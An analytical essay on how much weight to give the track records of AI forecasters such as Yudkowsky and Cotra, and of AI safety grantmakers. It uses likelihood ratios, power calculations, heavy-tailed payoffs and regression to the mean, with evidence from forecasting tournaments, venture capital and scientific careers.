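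His argument still has considerable merit. Matthews had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Few were, and he concludes that these institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in trying. A correct bet is stronger evidence of good judgement when most experts reject it than when everybody makes it. Sceptics have not done well since then either. A writer in The Argument, an online magazine, reviewed 2025 predictions about AI and was struck by how badly those based on gut feeling had done.

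Matthews briefly mentions one counterexample, the Extropians, a circle of futurists most active in the 1990s. He links to an essay by the writer Maxwell Tabarrok on their predictions, which he describes as a case of speculative reasoning going badly wrong. The Extropians deserve more attention than he gives them because they reasoned in much the same way, from first principles and extrapolated trends, about technologies that did not exist yet. Some of the people were the same too, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the Extropians' discussions and later did more than almost anyone to start the field of AI safety. Counting the Extropians' bets on nanotechnology and greatly extended lifespans alongside AI gives a record of one enormous success and several failures. That record is a good reason to listen to such people, but not to accept their next prediction.

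### Yudkowsky's mixed record

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collected failures, whereas Matthews had collected successes. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were taking his word for it. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

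Two of Garfinkel's six examples are clear misses. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three more examples are debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would improve itself and transform the world using little computing power. Since then, progress has depended on huge amounts of it. In the early 2010s, he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps. He later relied on theorems about rational choice, though critics say we can learn little from them about how real AI systems will behave. Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky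 had never, to Garfinkel's knowledge, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. In a footnote he defended this as fair when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. If readers have heard only about the successes, a list of failures corrects their impression, but it doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is right. A full list would also include successes, such as his side of a bet with Christiano on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His rivals' records would need the same full review. Garfinkel notes that Hanson, who came out of the 2008 debate looking better on computing power, had praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

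The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly, replying that for people who break new ground "a mixed record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought this mattered less than his ability to find the right questions. Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, that will rarely change whether a grant in such an uncertain field is worth making.

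Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed with Ngo about the numbers. Shah estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. Someone who believes that should think that preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Someone who puts the risk below 50%, as Shah does, would discount pandemic work by less than a factor of two. The value of pandemic work differs by a factor of several thousand between the two views, which would change how a funder divides its money. Ngo answered that nobody should borrow one number from Yudkowsky and ignore the rest of his views, which include deep pessimism about what money can achieve in AI safety. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight.

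Garfinkel replied to Ngo that thinking innovatively and giving accurate probabilities are different skills, which seems right. He imagined someone who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many people would have raised their own estimates, but that wouldn't show that 50% had been reasonable. A funder looking for people with original research ideas should care mostly about the innovative thinking Ngo describes. But a funder dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs accurate probabilities, and Yudkowsky's early insight is weak evidence that he can supply them.

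### How well researchers forecast 2025

Matthews also argues that people from this community are good at predicting AI over short periods. He calls the 2025 predictions of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, and Peter Wildeford, a regular high scorer in forecasting competitions, very accurate. Unlike most claims about track records, this one can be checked against scores. Both took part in a survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), that had 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

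Respondents forecast five tests of AI ability, four of OpenAI's own risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
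| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Cotra's third place is impressive, especially because she answered on 13 December, about a week before OpenAI announced its o3 model. That model raised the best mathematics score from 2% to 24%, and people who answered after the announcement could take it into account.

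But a rank shows only how someone did against the other entrants. The organisers recruited mainly through their newsletter and social media. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. So Cotra beat hundreds of people who were paying close attention to AI, which is harder than beating the general public. Her rank doesn't show that the group as a whole forecasts better than the institutions Matthews criticises, because those institutions didn't enter. The questions also overlapped, since a model that does better on one of these tests usually does better on the others.

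Cotra was harder on herself than Matthews was. In her review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been too optimistic about almost every test except mathematics and had "completely bombed" the revenue question, for which she had forecast about $17 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey's starting figure, which was probably too low. The same growth rate applied to $6.4 billion, which now seems more accurate, would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, still well short of the outcome.

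In January 2026 she published ten new predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them an 80% chance and the other five 20%, so she should expect about five to come true. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by mid-August two clearly had, one probably had, and she counted another as met in spirit. That is consistent with good calibration, but she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. So after being mostly too optimistic about AI's abilities the year before, she was too cautious in 2026.

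Other well-known forecasters in the field have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, was too fast, at least at first. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### From one year to twenty-five

Funders need to know what AI will be like in ten years as well as next year, and accuracy over one year may be a poor guide to accuracy over ten. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted next year's test scores about as well as people who expected such machines later. Epoch AI found that the second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results gave no reason to trust one group's long-range view over the other's.

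A larger study found the same thing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and the rest "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A donor therefore can't settle the argument about AI risk by siding with the most accurate forecasters. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right.

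Skill didn't carry over well between subjects either. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. This supports Matthews's view that people who had thought hard about AI foresaw more than good forecasters who hadn't, although the experts were also surprised. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

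Direct evidence about longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy looked for it because its grants often depend on what happens a decade or more ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts for the organisation and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could describe a chess computer or something far more capable. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard when no one planned to check.

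The bets that Matthews admires have most of these problems. He says the people he met were united by an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important and would probably improve quickly. As he describes it, that view has no date or probability, and it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong by 2026. Yudkowsky's guess about nanotechnology did have a date, so Garfinkel listed it as a failure. Evaluators who aren't careful will reward people for being vague.

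Muehlhauser thought the best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most of the forecasts in Tetlock's best-known project looked only one to six months ahead. His older studies included forecasts for up to 25 years, and the outcomes are now known. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

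*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear questions. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The specialists' advantage also grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. This is some evidence that expertise helps with predicting the distant future, but the study deliberately asked about things that change slowly and rarely. The follow-up suggests that the high scores came from a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

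AI changes much faster than borders do, and Cotra's own work shows how much harder that makes long-range forecasting. Before her short-range successes, she was best known for "bio anchors", a model that estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computing power it might need. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* attributes the model's failure mostly to one mistaken input, the speed at which algorithms improve, and partly to smaller errors in the same direction. An error in a growth rate compounds over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a forecaster assumes they only double, the estimate of their efficiency is off by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 58 after ten.

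Some medium-term forecasts have done better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he pointed out that the story had anticipated the software that lets language models work as agents. Many of its other predictions came true and some did not. Five years is long enough for a forecast to be useful to a funder and short enough to check. But this is only one story, and it is well known partly because it turned out well.

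For now, a good record over one or two years should count most when a grant depends on what AI will do in the next few years, such as funding to test the coming generation of models, and less when a donor is estimating how likely catastrophe is. The next large set of questions from the 2022 study can be scored in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes they will show whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

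## Testing a handful of successes against chance

Yudkowsky's win over Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad differs from most of the field's well-known successes because both men gave odds beforehand. Anyone can use those odds to calculate how much the win should raise their opinion of Yudkowsky. A donor can do the same calculation for a funder's grants if the record includes the failures.

### A bet with stated odds

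At the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, and about 8% of them win gold. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about when an AI would win gold. Christiano wrote up their positions three months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), with credibility rather than money at stake. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would win gold under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

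Yudkowsky won at the last of the four contests. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The Olympiad's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

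A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Gold was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's odds as on Christiano's (0.16 / 0.08), so the ratio is 2. An observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should move from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, or from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same observer would have moved only from 50% to 52% for Christiano.

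Observers usually learn little from bets on unlikely events, because both sides expect the event not to happen. If 16% was the right probability, an observer would need about 87 bets like this one, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

Even the move to 67% is too large for anyone deciding whose general view of AI to trust. One commenter called a 2-to-1 update far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested about 1.05 to 1. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but observers wanted to know whose underlying model of AI was right. Suppose the person with the better model gives the better number a fraction *q* of the time. The ratio is then (1 + *q*) / (2 − *q*). If *q* is 60%, the ratio falls to 1.14, and the observer moves from 50% to 53%. The commenter's 1.05 implies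 a *q* of 54%.

The two men may also have been predicting slightly different events. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, several months after that year's contest. Christiano would have given that version a probability of about 10%, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.6.

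Luck in the choice of problems affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new AI capabilities, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was extremely hard. Most years have two hard problems. With a second one, the same systems might have solved only four, although the threshold for gold would probably have been lower too. Christiano had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and neither Google's system nor OpenAI's solved it in 2025. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that, so the two forecasts can't be compared as a ratio.

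Christiano's losing forecast was still better than the 2.3% from the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study. The result was about 3.5 times as likely under Christiano's forecast as under theirs, and 7 times as likely under Yudkowsky's.

Christiano wished he and Yudkowsky had a bigger portfolio of bets, but they had little success finding other disagreements that time would settle. He also thought Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, which makes it a poor sample of their differences. The win deserves some credit, but much less than people tend to give a famous prediction that came true.

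### Three hits in ten grants

Funders rarely publish odds, so a donor has to assume some. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an ordinary funder's grants are hits and 20% of a skilled funder's are. Suppose also that grants succeed or fail independently and that all funders choose among equally risky projects. One funder makes ten grants and has three hits.

An ordinary funder would have exactly three hits in ten 5.7% of the time, and a skilled one 20.1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.5. If the donor believed beforehand that one funder in five was skilled, the odds of skill were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 4, or a 47% chance that the funder is skilled. That is more than double the original 20%, but the funder is still slightly more likely to be ordinary.

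The result depends heavily on the number of misses. Each hit doubles the odds of skill (0.2 / 0.1), and each miss multiplies them by 0.89 (0.8 / 0.9), so about six misses cancel one hit. The table shows the same three hits alongside different numbers of misses.

| Record | Likelihood ratio for skill | Chance of skill, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hits, with the misses left out | 8 | 67% |
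| 3 hits in 10 grants | 3.5 | 47% |
| 3 hits in 12 grants | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3 hits in 20 grants | 1.1 | 21% |
| 3 hits in 30 grants | 0.33 | 8% |

A donor who hears only about the three hits will tend to reason as in the top row. Three hits from 20 grants are almost no evidence for or against the funder's skill, and three from 30 are evidence against it.

The donor's starting belief matters more than the assumed 20% success rate for skilled funders. Three hits in ten are at most 4.6 times as likely under any other success rate as under the ordinary 10%, with the maximum at 30%. With the original ratio of 3.5, a donor who thought that only 5% of funders were skilled should end up at 16%, and one who started at 50% should end up at 78%. Two donors can therefore reason correctly from the same record and still disagree about whether to trust the funder.

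### How many grants it takes

A donor who doesn't want to rely on a starting belief could run a conventional significance test, with a pass mark that an ordinary funder reaches at most 5% of the time. For ten grants, the pass mark is four hits. A skilled funder reaches it only 12% of the time, so the test misses most skilled funders.

The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of trials needed:

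N = ((*a* × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two success rates, *a* is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and *b* is 0.842 for 80% power. With rates of 10% and 20%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4 = 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 69, so the donor needs about 70 independent grants. NIST uses the same two rates in an example about a factory watching for faulty products, but with 90% power, which requires 102 trials. Correcting for the fact that successes come in whole numbers adds about ten to either figure.

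| Pace | Time to make 70 bets |
|---|---|
| One research direction every two years | 140 years |
| 5 grants a year | 14 years |
| 10 grants a year | 7 years |
| 20 grants a year | 3.5 years |
| 200 grants a year | About 4 months |

These times don't include the wait for results. If a grant takes three years to judge, a funder making ten grants a year needs a decade. No individual researcher will make enough major bets to pass such a test, so anyone choosing between researchers has to look at more than their successes.

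Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but these provide less evidence of skill than the same number of independent grants would, because many of them depend on the same developments in AI. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two grants is just 0.02, even an unlimited number of grants provides no more evidence than 50 independent ones. Large funders can still learn from their records, especially about which types of grant do better than others.

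Venture capital offers real data on a similar problem. Coefficient Giving makes this comparison because a few enormous successes produce most of the value in both fields. Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues (2016) studied institutions that invest in private equity, which includes venture capital and buyouts. They compared the institutions' returns with those from a simulation that assigned the same funds at random. The actual returns varied more, which suggests that some institutions are better at choosing funds.

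Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, estimated that the top quarter of firms running private equity funds have expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter, so differences in skill are large. But they found venture capital results so noisy that investors would need to see 25 or more of a firm's past funds to identify the best firms with reasonable certainty. A firm that raised a fund every three years would take about 75 years to build that record.

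They also traced 44% of the apparent link between a firm's successive results to funds that overlapped in time and went through the same market conditions. AI safety funders who were all active during the boom after ChatGPT should expect a similar effect. The venture capital evidence supports Coefficient Giving's belief that past performance predicts future results, but it also suggests that a short list of successes is a poor way to find people who will keep performing well.

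### The best of sixty

An ordinary funder in the example has only a 7% chance of three or more hits in ten grants, but such records become likely when many funders are making grants. Among 60 ordinary funders, about as many as the higher estimate of full-time AI safety grantmakers, about four would have such a record by luck (60 × 0.07 = 4.2). There is a 99% chance that at least one would, and a 54% chance that at least one would have four or more hits. Donors are most likely to hear about the funders with these records.

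The 7% is the chance that an ordinary funder would have three or more hits. A donor wants a different number, the chance that a funder with three or more hits is ordinary, and that depends on how many of the 60 funders are skilled. If 12 are skilled and 48 are ordinary, about 3.9 of the skilled funders and 3.4 of the ordinary ones would have three or more hits, so slightly over half of the good records would belong to skilled funders. If only three were skilled, four in five of the good records would belong to ordinary funders.

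Eight of the 12 skilled funders would have two hits or fewer. A donor who funds only people with conspicuous successes would pass over most of these skilled funders, and would probably never learn of the mistake.

Raising the standard would exclude even more of the skilled funders. To keep the chance below 5% that any of 60 ordinary funders passes, a donor would have to require six hits in ten grants, which fewer than 1% of skilled funders would achieve.

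The same problem came up in the Olympiad bet. Christiano's rules did not allow a company to make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold. But he would have accepted a single success among a hundred companies that each made one attempt, because he was betting on whether any AI could do it. That was sensible for a bet about AI, but it would be a bad way to decide which of the hundred companies to invest in, since the winner might just have been lucky.

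*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a similar example from the mathematician Terence Tao, in which a team leader submits only the best of six students' answers to each problem, or quietly withdraws when none is good enough. Students who might not always win bronze under normal conditions could then look like reliable gold medallists. A funder's list of highlights can overstate its skill in the same way, even if everything on the list is true.

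### When one grant outweighs all the others

Counting hits leaves out how much each one is worth. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, because it suspected that philanthropic results are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values make up much of the total.

Suppose two funders each make 20 independent grants, where a hit is worth 1,000 units and any other grant is worth 1. Each of the first funder's grants has a 1% chance of being a hit, so its grants are worth about 11 units on average, and hits provide 91% of that value. The second funder is better, with a 2% chance of a hit on each grant, and so produces almost twice as much value in the long run.

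| Hits in 20 grants | Ordinary funder | Funder twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 66.8% |
| One | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 6.0% |

The most likely result for both funders is no hits. If a donor compares the two, the better funder has more hits only 28% of the time, and the worse funder has more 13% of the time. In the other 59% of comparisons they tie, usually at zero. A donor who backed the funder with more hits and tossed a coin to break ties would choose the better funder 58% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, even though the better funder is nearly twice as good.

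The likelihood ratios are correspondingly small. If the donor starts with a 20% chance that a funder is the better kind, a record of 20 grants without a hit lowers it only to 17%. One hit among the 20 raises it only to 29%, even though that hit is worth 50 times as much as 20 ordinary grants combined. The test used above would need about 790 grants, or 40 years at 20 a year, to distinguish the two funders with 80% power.

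Hits also differ in size, so comparing funders by total value may mostly reflect which one had the largest single hit. A donor can be confident that this funder has done a great deal of good and still know little about its skill.

All the rates in these examples are invented, because good real ones are hard to find. Peter Hurford tried to get some. He was sympathetic to Open Philanthropy's hits-based approach but worried that its success stories from venture capital were just survivorship bias, and that with poor selection it could amount to giving at random. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) he offered $1,500 to anyone who could find out. One of his ideas was to add up the value of the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and compare it with everything they had spent. He later raised the offer to $2,000 and found a volunteer, but gave up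 in August 2017. Most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and the records that did exist typically started after 2000.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the same gap in a footnote to its 2016 essay. The essay gave examples of great philanthropic successes, such as the research behind the contraceptive pill, but not the number of failed projects for each one. Open Philanthropy responded that the examples did not come from a huge pool of philanthropists. This is reasonable, but a small pool of philanthropists can still make thousands of grants.

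### What a low success rate shows

Heavy tails were also central to an argument in the comments under Sempere's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere was disappointed by the 30 to 40% success rate he found, but one commenter's first reaction was that so many grants had gone well that the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk. Sempere found it strange to think better of a fund because more of its grants had failed.

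Both reactions can make sense, depending on what the fund was trying to do. Suppose four funds make 20 grants each. Safe projects are worth 1 unit if they succeed, and a competent funder's safe projects succeed 80% of the time. Long shots are worth 100 units if they succeed, which happens 10% of the time.

| Fund | Safe projects that succeeded | Long shots that succeeded | Success rate | Total value |
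|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects, badly chosen | 7 of 20 | – | 35% | 7 |
| Safe projects, well chosen | 16 of 20 | – | 80% | 16 |
| A mix of both | 6 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 35% | 106 |
| Long shots only | – | 2 of 20 | 10% | 200 |

The fund that chose its safe projects badly and the fund with a mix have the same success rate, but the mix produced 15 times as much value. Poor selection and healthy risk-taking predict that 35% of grants will succeed about equally well, so the success rate alone gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't help decide between them. Success rates from other funders would help only if those funders had backed similarly risky projects.

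Sempere's intuition is right whenever the type of project is known. More failures then always count against the funder, whether the projects are safe or long shots. A low success rate can count in a funder's favour only when an observer doesn't know which type the funder chose and takes the failures as a sign that it chose long shots.

In his replies, Sempere worked out that this would be good news only if the fund were choosing among "golden tickets", "sure things" and "duds", with the golden tickets so valuable that a mixture of them and duds was worth much more than the sure things. He doubted that real grants were like this. He expected the impact of an organisation such as GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, to fall along a long tail instead of being all or nothing. If such an organisation failed repeatedly, he would think less of its prospects.

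The commenter worried that funders who pick only projects that look typical or safe will miss the outliers. In theory, such a funder could do worse than a lottery. In the example where one grant in 100 is worth 1,000 units, grants chosen at random are worth 11 units on average. A funder who avoided anything unusual might miss every hit and make only solid grants worth 3 units each. That funder would have no failures but would produce about a quarter as much value as the lottery. The commenter thought it implausible that the real fund was doing worse than chance, and Sempere's results give no evidence that it was.

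Someone else noticed that about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short, and took this as a sign that the fund was well calibrated. That depends on whether "expected" means the average result or the typical one. In the example with hits worth 1,000 units, 99% of grants fall below the average of 11, so an even split suggests that Sempere was comparing grants with their typical results. This fits his method of judging each grant by its own stated purpose. A funder can be accurate about typical results and still be poor at finding the rare grants that matter most.

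One commenter wanted an extra class for grants that had done extremely well. Sempere agreed, and said that leaving out total value was one of the things he liked least about his evaluation. Another commenter pointed out that his results were compatible with a single grant producing 99% of the fund's impact. The extra class would have been useful, but 23 grants are too few for it to reveal much about skill. If each grant had a 1% chance of extreme success at an ordinary fund and a 2% chance at a better one, exactly one such success among the 23 would favour the better fund by 1.6 to 1, and none would favour the ordinary fund by about 1.3 to 1.

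The fund's own forecasts would have been more useful. Sempere did not have the applications or any estimates of how likely each project was to succeed. In the table above, the fund that chose its safe projects badly would have forecast 16 successes but had seven, which would happen by bad luck only about once in 66,000. The fund with a mix of projects would have forecast 7.6 successes and also had seven, close to its forecast.

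## Estimating how far a good record will fall back toward the average

A donor who finds a funder with three hits in ten grants can usually expect fewer than three from the next ten, even if the funder is skilled and stays just as skilled.

In the earlier example of 60 funders, 48 are ordinary, with a 10% chance of a hit on each grant, and 12 are skilled, with a 20% chance. About seven of the 60 would have three or more hits in their first ten grants, and those seven would average 3.4. If everyone then made ten more grants, the same seven would average 1.5 hits, while the 18 or so funders who began with no hits would improve to an average of 1.1. These changes would happen without any change in the funders' judgement, because the seven stood out partly through skill and partly through luck, and only their skill would carry over to the next ten grants.

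This is regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone selects people on a noisy measure. It also works backwards in time. If a donor picked the funders with three or more hits in their second ten grants, those funders' first ten would also average 1.5 hits, and a decline over time could not explain that lower earlier average.

People tend to find a reason for the fall anyway, such as complacency or growing too fast. Sometimes they are right, but one bad run is weak evidence for such a cause. Even with no change in skill, a funder picked from the seven has a 22% chance of getting no hits in its next ten grants.

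### How much to discount three hits in ten

How far a record should fall depends on its reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's measured records that reflects lasting differences between them. If reliability is 1, the differences will all reappear in new bets. If it is 0, they are all noise. Shrinkage means moving an observed result toward the group average in proportion to how noisy it is:

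estimate = average + reliability × (record − average)

To estimate how far a funder's hit rate will fall back toward the average, a donor can add imaginary grants with average results to the real ones. Suppose the funder has 3 hits and 7 misses, the average hit rate is 10%, and the donor gives that average the weight of 20 grants. The donor adds 2 hits and 18 misses to the funder's record, which makes 5 hits in 30 grants, or 17%. The reliability of the record is *n* / (*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of real grants and *m* is the number of imaginary ones.

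| Weight of the average | Reliability of ten grants | Estimate from 3 hits in 10 | Estimate from 30 hits in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 past bets | 0.50 | 20% | 28% |
| 20 past bets | 0.33 | 17% | 27% |
| 100 past bets | 0.09 | 12% | 20% |

The funder looks better than average in every row, but its advantage varies a lot. With a weight of 10, the donor should expect one more hit from the funder's next ten grants than from an average funder's. With a weight of 100, the donor should expect only about 0.2 more hits, which might not be worth much effort. After 100 grants, the choice of weight matters less.

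The weight doesn't have to be a guess if enough funders have published full records. Funders with identical skill would still have different hit rates by chance, and real differences in skill spread the rates further apart. The extra spread gives the weight. Let *p* be the average hit rate, *n* the number of grants each funder made, and *v* the variance of the funders' observed hit rates. The variance of their true hit rates is then

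*s*² = (*nv* − *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*n* − 1)

and the weight is

*m* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*² − 1

With ten grants each and an average of 10%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 11.3 points, *v* is about 0.0129, *s*² is 0.0043, and the weight is 20. An observed standard deviation of 12.8 points would give a weight of 10, and 9.9 points would give a weight of 100.

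These numbers are close together, and with 60 funders the measured standard deviation would typically be off by about one point. An error that size would make a weight of 100 indistinguishable from no differences in skill, and a weight of 20 barely distinguishable. The funders would also need to agree on what counts as a hit and take similar risks. Nobody seems to have published such a dataset for AI safety.

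### Evidence from scientific careers

Researchers have been able to measure the reliability of scientists' track records because scientists produce many papers and databases record how often other people cite them. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and scored each paper by its citations after ten years.

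A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won his for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. So the timing of a scientist's biggest success seems to be luck. But luck alone could not explain why some physicists' papers consistently attracted more citations than others'.

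Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a scientist's *Q* can be estimated from the average logarithm of their citations, which one enormous success barely affects. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95% had a *Q* that changed no more between the first and second halves of their careers than noise would produce.

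*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a *Q* of only 4.8 because none of his other films came close to its popularity, while Christopher Nolan has a *Q* of 1,719. Luck's share of the variance in the logarithm of impact, *R*, was 0.517 in theoretical computer science and 0.555 in astronomy.

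These figures can be turned into reliabilities. Averaging over *n* works leaves the variance of the personal factor unchanged and divides the variance of luck by *n*, so the reliability of the average is

*n*(1 − *R*) / (*n*(1 − *R*) + *R*)

In theoretical computer science, that figure is 0.48 after one paper and 0.82 after five, so a donor would need to discount a record of five papers by less than a fifth. This suggests small samples can be very informative.

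The older study is much less encouraging. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for the personal factor, so luck's share is 82%. Reliability is then 0.18 after one paper and 0.53 after five, and it takes about 20 papers to reach 0.82. The later study put luck's share at only 54% for physics, so the field doesn't explain the difference. Both studies applied the same model to physicists and had an author in common, but their estimates differ on whether a donor needs five papers or 20.

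One possible reason is noise in the estimates of the personal factor, *Q*. A scientist who was lucky on most of ten papers will appear to have a high *Q*, so the spread of estimated *Q*s includes some luck. Janosov and colleagues fitted the variances by maximum likelihood and describe no correction for this. But they included only scientists with at least ten papers, which limits the error. Even if every computer scientist had exactly ten papers and the fit made no allowance for noise, luck's true share would be 0.57 instead of 0.52.

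Their supplement also contains a discrepancy, because the formula for *R* uses variances but the published values match numbers labeled as standard deviations. If the labels are right, luck's share is 0.53 in theoretical computer science and 0.61 in astronomy. This change is again too small to explain the gap between the studies. The supplement also has a row for psychology that implies a share of 0.73, well above the 0.50 to 0.55 reported for the other fields, so the results may be sensitive to the data or the fitting.

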